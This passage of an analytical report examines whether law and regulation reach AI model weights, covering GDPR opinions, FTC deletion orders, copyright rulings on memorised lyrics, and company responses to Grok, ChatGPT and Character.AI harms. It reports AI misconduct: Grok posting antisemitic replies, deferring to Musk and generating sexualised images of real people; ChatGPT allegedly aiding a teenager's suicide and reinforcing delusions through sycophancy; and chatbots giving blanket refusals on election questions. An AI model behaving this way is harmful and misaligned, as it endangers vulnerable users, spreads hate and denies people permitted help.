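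These interventions are part of a large programme. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that it engaged with companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek, on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

The GDPR applies to a trained model's weights only if they count as personal data, because it doesn't cover anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, Lindqvist can complain about what the chatbot tells people but has no rights over the weights.

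When Meta's plans raised this issue, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, for a common position. Its first question was when an AI model may be considered anonymous (Data Protection Commission, 2024). In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and told authorities to judge each model separately.

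A model passes the Board's test for anonymity only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data through questions, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including deliberate attacks. Developers who claim that their model is anonymous need documents to support this, for example on how they selected the training data and how well the model resisted extraction attempts.

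The Hamburg data protection authority had taken the opposite view in July 2024, in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, which no longer refer to a particular person. Even if a model produces a correct statement about someone, on this view the personal data arise only in the output. The authority concluded that storing a model does not count as processing personal data, and that rights of access, correction and erasure apply only to the service's inputs and outputs.

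| Situation | European Data Protection Board | Hamburg authority |
|---|---|---|
| A developer finishes a model | It must show that the risk of extraction is insignificant, or treat the model as containing personal data | It must have trained lawfully, but the weights need no separate test |
| Lindqvist asks for a correction | Her rights may extend to the weights if the model fails the test | Her rights cover the chatbot's answers, so an effective filter could be enough |
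| Another company downloads the weights | It may be holding personal data and should check how the developer trained the model | Holding the weights is outside the GDPR, but using them to answer questions about people may not be |

Hamburg's position fits how models work in most cases, and OpenAI describes its own weights similarly. But it is harder to defend when a model reliably repeats a passage about a real person, because anyone with the weights can then recover the information without seeing the original page. OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from repeating training data suggest that this happens. The Board's test covers such cases without treating every model as containing personal data about everyone in its training set.

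The Board's approach has its own difficulty, because a developer can test whether known attacks succeed but can't try every question about every person, and a better attack may appear after release. A model that seemed anonymous could then turn out not to be. If its weights were open, the developer could not recall copies already downloaded.

The Board's position probably carries more legal weight. PPC Land reports that the Rome court annulled the Italian fine relying on an earlier Board opinion, issued under the same article of the GDPR, and held that the Italian authority had to follow it. Other courts might disagree, and the earlier opinion concerned which authority was responsible for a case. Still, a national authority would find it difficult to prefer Hamburg's paper to Opinion 28/2024.

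In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data from which a company has removed the names can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people concerned. The case did not involve AI. Applied to models, its reasoning would support the Board's focus on what a particular holder can extract, but it might also help a company that lacks the means to extract anything.

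The Rome judgment left the status of weights open, and the Holmen complaint may do so too. Jansen argues that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The murder story, with its correct details about Holmen's family, appeared factual. The Irish regulator could therefore uphold the complaint on the basis of ChatGPT's answer alone, and might then require only a better filter.

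## Can a court or regulator reach the weights?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete trained models, and a German court has barred OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics of nine songs in its models' weights. But the FTC's orders concerned small, specialised systems, and OpenAI has appealed against the German ruling. None of these cases is known to have made a developer retrain or withdraw a general-purpose language model.

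### Models deleted by order of the FTC

The FTC's orders require the company to delete the whole model, which avoids the difficulty of correcting one fact about Clara Lindqvist in its weights.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC (2021), it turned on face recognition automatically for most users, who could not turn it off, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite having promised to delete them. Millar and Marshall add that it combined users' photos with millions of public ones to develop face recognition services, which it sold to businesses. The final order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, the "face embeddings" (numerical descriptions of faces) it had taken without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' images.

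Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In his statement, quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, he called this a correction of earlier settlements that had let companies keep such algorithms.

In 2022, the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight loss app that had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. According to the FTC, the companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data illegally collected from children under 13 and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the children's data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). However, the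 FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out, so the companies may have had no model to delete.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, its December 2023 settlement required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell its suppliers to do the same. It also had to stop using face recognition for five years. The company told reporters that the program was a limited pilot it had dropped more than three years earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*. If so, the deletion had very little effect on its business.

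The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid was mainly about careless use of facial recognition. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* lists failures to test the system's accuracy, train employees and address the risk of harm to particular racial groups. The FTC has therefore demanded deletion even when the way a company obtained its data was not the main problem.

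These systems were far smaller than today's language models. The FTC did not publish their size or cost, but face recognition models of that period typically had tens of millions of weights, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Deleting a large language model would also affect the many other businesses that build their products on it.

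Applied literally to such a model, the words "in whole or in part" would require deleting all its weights because of one improperly obtained batch of data, however small. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose that on a developer that contested it.

### Nine song lyrics in GPT-4

Copyright law can also reach the weights if they count as a copy of a protected work. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, persuaded the Munich Regional Court of this on November 11, 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), bans OpenAI from reproducing nine song lyrics inside language models, as it did in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A separate ban covers the chatbot's answers, and an output filter could satisfy that one. OpenAI can be fined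 up to €250,000 for each violation.

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five songs. For the other four, it gave a correct verse or chorus mixed with invented lines. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for ChatGPT to have matched them by chance.

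OpenAI argued that users can provoke such answers. To demonstrate this, it wrote a 13-part riddle whose solutions, strung together, formed lines from two of the songs. The court replied that GEMA's short questions were nothing like the riddle, and that the comparison supported GEMA.

The judges then had to decide whether a memorised lyric is a copy. Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that allows people to perceive it, if necessary with technical help. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards part of the sound, and so is an image file that scatters the information about a picture throughout the file. The court therefore thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the weights, or that nobody could identify which numbers contained a particular song. The judgment leaves open "how memorization works in detail" (translated by Taylor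 Wessing, 2025). The model's ability to reproduce the lyrics recognisably was enough. The Hamburg data protection authority had reasoned the opposite way about personal data.

German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not copies that remain in the finished model, because those serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all, a limit that could affect far more training data than the nine songs in the case.

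OpenAI asked for six months to comply. The judges refused, because GEMA had sent a warning letter more than a year earlier and OpenAI had said training a new model takes six months. They also pointed out that OpenAI could buy a licence.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that developers could comply through a combination of internal guidelines, output filters, licences and retraining of future versions. On the court's reasoning, guidelines and filters would not satisfy the ban on copies in the model, because the court held that a copy exists even if extracting it requires full access to the weights. A licence would satisfy the ban without OpenAI having to change the weights.

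There is no record that OpenAI retrained a model because of the judgment. It stopped offering GPT-4 in ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, but that was more than six months before the ruling. A newer model that had memorised the same lyrics would probably fall under the ban too, because the order refers to language models in general and names the two versions as examples. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). In the meantime, GEMA could enforce each of the two bans if it put up €200,000 as security.

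The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from storing six songs as parameters in a model in Germany and from offering a model containing them there. It also barred Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* explains that the judges applied American law to the copying in the United States and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

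Suno's model ran on servers in Germany for German users, so a ban on storage alone might only have made the company move the weights abroad. The ban on offering the model in Germany would still apply after such a move. But Suno could comply with both German bans by blocking users in Germany and removing the model from servers there, which would change who can access the model but not the weights themselves.

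### Why the English High Court found no copy

A week before the judgment against OpenAI, the English High Court ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, had objected to training on its pictures, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025).

That left a claim for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made abroad. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that software can be an "article" under this law. She also accepted that training on infringing copies had altered the model's weights, according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025). But the weights had stored only patterns and features learned from the pictures, never the pictures.

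By the end of the trial, the argument had narrowed to whether a model that never contained a copy can be an infringing copy because its developer used copies to make it. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces the judge's reasoning that, under earlier case law, an article that holds an infringing copy stops being an infringing copy when it no longer contains that copy. The judge reasoned that a model that never contained a copy could not be an infringing copy merely because the copying and the training happened at the same time.

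The Munich and London rulings describe weights very differently, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls them a direct contradiction, but the courts also started from different facts. The chatbot in the Munich case had recited the lyrics, while the London judge ruled on a model that, on the facts before her, stored no pictures. The Munich court also distinguishes learning patterns from a work, which it allows, from absorbing the work itself.

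A language model could therefore contain a copy of a famous chorus but not of an obscure photo caption that appeared once in its training data. An English court shown that a model can reproduce whole songs might reach the same result as the Munich court, but it would first have to accept that being able to generate a text amounts to storing it.

In December 2025, Smith allowed Getty to appeal because the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) appeared in the week the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work. If the court agrees, a model trained abroad on infringing copies could itself be unlawful in the UK even if it had memorised nothing. Such a ruling would reach the weights because of where the training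 data came from, much as the FTC's order against Everalbum did.

The EU's Court of Justice may also influence the German appeal. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, notes that the Munich judges mentioned a case pending before the EU court, C-250/25. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to that court has suggested, in what appears to be the same case, that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. If developers were liable only for answers, they would again be free to use a filter.

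### Lyrics and pirated books in American courts

American music publishers, including Universal, sued Anthropic in October 2023 because its chatbot Claude reproduced song lyrics, much as ChatGPT did in the German case. Judge Eumi Lee approved a partial agreement between the two sides in January 2025. It requires Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails and apply similar ones to the inputs and outputs of future models and products. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective, and it has to investigate if the publishers report that they have failed.

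The agreement did not require Anthropic to destroy data or retrain a model. It also left open whether training on the lyrics was lawful. In March 2025, Lee refused to ban that training while the case continued. The agreement also covers Anthropic's later models, which gives the publishers one practical advantage over a single round of retraining.

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, and its copies of them, after the final judgment. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and kept them in a central collection. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building this collection from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

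The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. This fits Alsup's ruling, in which he faulted how the company had obtained and stored the books. The settlement also does not release Anthropic from claims about what its models produce, so an author could still sue if Claude recites their book.

Other American rulings have not treated weights as copies either. According to Taylor Wessing, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* considered memorisation only as a possible source of market harm. On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on Westlaw's material (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court said this was not a case about generative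 AI, and that Ross no longer operates.

### The FTC's current investigation

The FTC could still ask for changes to a large model. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

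That is a company's warning about a possible outcome, and the FTC has not announced any order. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which it also used for its past deletion orders. If it found that a company had trained on improperly obtained data, the Everalbum order would be the obvious precedent. If it found careless safeguards, it could cite Rite Aid, but it could also demand better testing and filters, which would disrupt consumers much less than losing a widely used model.

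### Does the threat of deletion change what developers collect?

A threat can matter even if it is unlikely. If repeating a training run costs $100 million, a 1% chance of having to do so justifies spending up to $1 million to avoid it. Leaving a known collection of pirated books out of the training data may well cost less. Song lyrics are harder to exclude because thousands of websites copy them.

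In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, The New York Times asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. A court in Munich also refused to grant a grace period, which shows that at least one court considers it reasonable to expect a developer to retrain.

Some evidence suggests that legal risk changes data practices before any court order. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", and in 2024 it looked for other ways to obtain books and began buying and scanning printed ones. But it kept the pirated files, and its concern was legal risk in general, not specifically losing a model. OpenAI's removal of duplicates from its training data is weaker evidence, because the company also has privacy and quality reasons for it. The copyright promises in the EU's Code of Practice change how signatories collect data,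 though they carry no threat of deletion.

Developers also have good reasons to doubt that a court or regulator will make them delete a large model. Two of the three companies subject to the FTC's best-known orders lost few or no models, and the American copyright cases ended in payments, filters or the destruction of files. Even in Munich, OpenAI could keep its weights by paying for a licence. A developer may also have replaced the disputed model before appeals end, although a successor trained on the same data could violate the same order.

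Deletion is therefore a credible threat to a company whose small model was built mainly on data it should not have had. For developers of large language models, the risk of a payment like the one in *Bartz* is probably a stronger reason to be careful about data than the risk of deletion, because such a payment has already happened.

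## What changed after public harms from Grok, ChatGPT and Character.AI?

OpenAI has published the best evidence that a company changed a model's weights after its chatbot was linked to serious harm. xAI edited Grok's system prompt, restricted who could use its image tools and blocked some requests. Character.AI first gave minors a separate model and later stopped them from chatting freely. Most of these changes followed lawsuits, bad publicity or new investigations, and none followed a final ruling.

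### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to posts on his social network, X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, in some cases unprompted. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Public outrage seems to have been the main pressure, since Turkey banned Grok at about the same time for a different reason, insulting the country's president.

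xAI's statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update to software that runs before the model. For 16 hours, old code had made Grok too easily influenced by the X posts it was reading, including extremist ones. The company called this "independent of the underlying language model". It removed the code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new system prompt.

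If that is right, both the cause and the repair were in the wrapper. The behaviour appeared and stopped within days, which supports this. But the explanation comes from xAI, and it does not rule out a fault in the model, which wrote the posts when given those instructions and that material. It also leaves the role of the "politically incorrect" line unclear, since xAI had added that line before the faulty update went live late on July 7.

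Grok 4, a new version of the model, soon showed a related problem. When asked about a contested subject, it looked for what Musk might have said and sided with him. xAI edited the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, the new prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated".

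xAI also said it intended to correct the habit of searching for Musk's posts in the model itself, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reported. That would mean changing the weights. Outsiders could read the edited prompt but had no similar way to check on the promised training, because xAI published little about its training data or methods.

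### Grok's sexualised images

In the summer of 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around the end of the year, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated and spread on X, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

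Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026. Four days later, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). This access control reduced the number of people who could make images on X, but subscribers could still request the same pictures.

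Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. California's attorney general started another, and several countries blocked Grok or began their own inquiries, as The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reported. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. X also promised to block users from creating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where this is illegal.

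The country limit is also access control. It is less clear which layer the editing ban changed, because X described it only as "technological measures", which could mean a filter, a new instruction or further training. A filter is most likely, given how fast X acted and how differently Grok behaved elsewhere.

Six male and three female Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok by uploading fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, first on January 14–16 and again on January 27–28, according to The Independent. Grok's public account on X no longer produced the earlier flood of sexualised pictures. But the Grok chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters warned that the person in the photo was vulnerable or would be humiliated, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*.

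This suggests that xAI put a restriction in the wrapper on only one route, although the two routes may have run different models. Either way, the January measures left the behaviour in at least one model that xAI offered to the public.

Diciu also describes a test by The Guardian in which people could still post sexualised images from the standalone app on X. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that the non-profit AI Forensics found Grok could still produce such images after January 14. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform in June, and that xAI then removed the links WIRED had found. Because WIRED's finding is about hosting, it doesn't establish that Grok was still making such images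 in June.

Partial restrictions relieved some official pressure. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, and Ofcom called X's announcement "a welcome development". The European Commission, however, opened an investigation into X on January 26.

British law also gave the regulator, Ofcom, more power over X than over the standalone Grok app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the app's creation of illegal images, because the Online Safety Act covers images that users share or find through a search, but generally not those that a chatbot makes for one person. The strictest new limits therefore applied on X, where Ofcom had the most power. That may be a coincidence, because X was also where the public could see the pictures.

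Neither investigation has produced a decision. Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts controlled by its own researchers, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) also describes one small change with an unusually clear cause. X immediately fixed its age gate after Ofcom found, and told the company, that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see the pornography behind it. The fault had no direct connection to the reports about Grok.

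The EU case was still open on December 3, 2026, as the EU ban on AI systems that undress people was starting to apply. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and accusations that xAI had trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. If those accusations are true, part of the problem is in the training data, which none of the measures announced in January addressed.

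### ChatGPT and users in distress

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had allegedly helped him plan his death and written a note for him, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). Within about a week, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days, including parental controls and a way to send sensitive conversations to a different model. OpenAI said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have affected its timing more than its content.

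OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to their teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detects acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate answers are on by default. Most of this is access control, although OpenAI did not specify how it would enforce the rules for age-appropriate answers.

OpenAI began testing the new routing in September. A router resembles an input filter, but it passes a message to another model instead of blocking it, so it changes which weights produce the answer without altering any of them. When a conversation turned to an emotional subject, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and happened message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was responding to complaints from people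 who had chosen the older GPT-4o, and he said they could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

On October 3, OpenAI changed the weights of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company post-trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional help. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers or advised on the approach.

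The results below concern answers that fell short of OpenAI's own written guidelines. Each score is the share of answers that met them in a set of deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use | Score, August 15 model | Score, October 3 model | Fall in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
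| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The columns measure different things. The estimate for suicide and self-harm in real use combines the effects of the new model and "additional safeguards", so it can't be credited to the weights alone. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their ratings don't isolate what changed in October. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

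The comparison between the August and October models comes closest to isolating the update's effect, but it probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, which made low starting scores likely. Language models graded the answers against OpenAI's policies. A model trained towards a company's definition of a good answer should do well on a test that uses the same definition, but clinicians who define a good answer differently might rate it lower.

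The update also appears to have affected more than conversations about distress. In the addendum, scores rose in nearly every other category of prohibited content, such as harassment and sexual exploitation, and fell slightly for extremism. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions dropped from 46% to 44%. A filter for conversations about suicide would not have changed those answers. But the drop is small, and OpenAI may have included other changes in the same update.

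Outside evidence also supports this. Kirgis and colleagues measured a sharp improvement in GPT-5 between August and October 2025, which fits the dates of this update but doesn't prove that the update caused it.

Lawsuits continued after the update. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, seven suits, six of them on behalf of adults, accused ChatGPT of driving people to suicide or harmful delusions. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and other companies to demand better testing and safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

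OpenAI's next update to the model's training dealt with danger that becomes clear only gradually. An ordinary question can mean something different if, an hour earlier, the same person wrote about wanting to die. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes further training to notice such signs during a conversation. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes and ChatGPT consults only when there is a serious safety concern. The notes are part of the text ChatGPT receives, and OpenAI trained it to use them, so this fix involves both the wrapper and the weights.

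In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe answers increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the user might harm somebody else. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the underlying scores. Rises from 20% to 30% and from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first would leave most answers unsafe.

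### Separate rules for teenagers

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18, based on signals such as their stated age, the age of their account and the hours they are usually active. If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. It applies the same restrictions when the user's age is uncertain, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

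OpenAI turned this into a distinct product in August. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Access control determines who gets these rules, but a filter would struggle to enforce the one against encouraging dependence. OpenAI refers to "age-appropriate model protections and product interventions" without saying what each does. The safety reports it publishes with new models now also include tests of how the models handle sensitive subjects with teenagers.

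OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, after states had begun to act against the company. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed it was cooperating with an investigation by a group of state attorneys general. The lawsuit and investigation may have hastened the launch, but OpenAI already had parental controls, age prediction and an earlier set of rules for under-18s.

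On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and helped people plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that its protections for young people go further than those of many competitors, and that rules should apply to the whole industry.

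The states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, along with civil penalties and damages. OpenAI could probably meet a demand for stronger protection with better age checks or filters, but excessive agreeableness is a disposition that would be difficult to correct without retraining. Some of the suits also seek limits on developing self-improving AI unless its alignment with human values can be demonstrated, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order could stop a model from being trained at all.

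### Character.AI's retreat from open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people create and talk to characters, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities. Families began suing the company in 2024 over harm to children. That December, it announced a separate model for users under 18, meant to steer them away from sensitive and suggestive material, and new filters on what they wrote and what the characters answered. The changes for minors therefore involved both the weights and the filters.

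The company gave up this arrangement less than a year later. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day initially, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that the safer version for teenagers would also disappear. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

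Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Kentucky sued the company in 2026, after the ban, in the first case brought by a state over an AI chatbot.

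Character.AI thus replaced a partly trained solution with access control. The new rule is simpler and probably protects a correctly identified child better than any model could. But it depends on Character.AI's age estimates, which use its own software and outside identity checks. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult now gets the adult version, with no model for teenagers to fall back on. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about both the age checks and the harms that chatbots may cause more broadly. The ban also does not help adults who become dependent on a character.

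### Blanket refusals on elections

In 2024, when many countries held national elections, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answered questions about elections with a stock refusal and referred users to a search engine, because both companies were worried about false information. The uniform wording suggests a filter. AI Forensics tested the chatbots that year and found that Copilot blocked far more election questions in English than in German. A topic filter that worked best in English is the simpler explanation, though a disposition in the model against discussing elections could also vary by language.

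Most AI companies did not adopt blanket refusals. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many political questions while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI answered them. The US procurement order of July 2025 probably also favours answering.

### Why some fixes reached the weights

Urgency explains much of the difference. xAI paused Grok's replies on the day of the antisemitic posts, and X restricted image editing within nine days of Ofcom's first contact. OpenAI released its new model more than five weeks after the Raine lawsuit, and it had been working with clinicians for some time before that. But urgency affects only the first response. xAI could have retrained the model after X restricted image editing in January, as OpenAI did once its first product changes were under way.

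The kind of harm matters more. Software can often detect a request to undress someone in a photo, or the resulting image, without knowing anything else about the user. Distress may emerge only over dozens of messages, none of them alarming alone. A filter that detected it could end the conversation or display a helpline number, but it couldn't write a patient reply that avoids confirming a delusion. OpenAI needed the model to answer differently, which required training.

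This kind of harm does not always lead to retraining. Character.AI's users could also become attached to a chatbot over weeks, but the company chose to exclude minors. Its legal exposure came largely from minors, so excluding them could remove most of the future risk. OpenAI could not do this to the same extent, because most of the people in the November lawsuits were adults.

Legal pressure seems to make companies act but not to determine which layer they change. xAI faced investigations on several continents over Grok's images, probably more official pressure than OpenAI faced before October 2025. It responded with subscription requirements, country blocks and unspecified technical measures. If a regulator is satisfied once the pictures disappear from X, the company has little reason to retrain the model.

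Binding rules played a smaller part in these changes than their timing might suggest. OpenAI released its October update before California's governor signed the companion chatbot law, SB 243, later that month. Some countries already had laws against sexual deepfakes when the Grok scandal began, and the prospect of enforcement surely mattered to X. Those laws most directly affected the country limit, which X applied where such images were illegal. Elsewhere, only xAI's own policies restricted users of the Grok chatbot.

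## What do companies' safety frameworks change?

Safety frameworks have mainly led companies to put filters and access controls around their most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but none of their frameworks requires new training data or new weights if the company can reduce the risk another way. The best-documented cases of removing dangerous material from training data involve open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's filters.

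A safety framework is a company's published commitment to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and put version 3.3 into effect in May 2026. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its promises as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic must have matching safeguards in place.

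OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A Tier 1 model is little more useful to a beginner than a search engine. A Tier 2 model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. A Tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself if someone connected it to laboratory equipment. The framework covers severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, so it doesn't help Clara Lindqvist.

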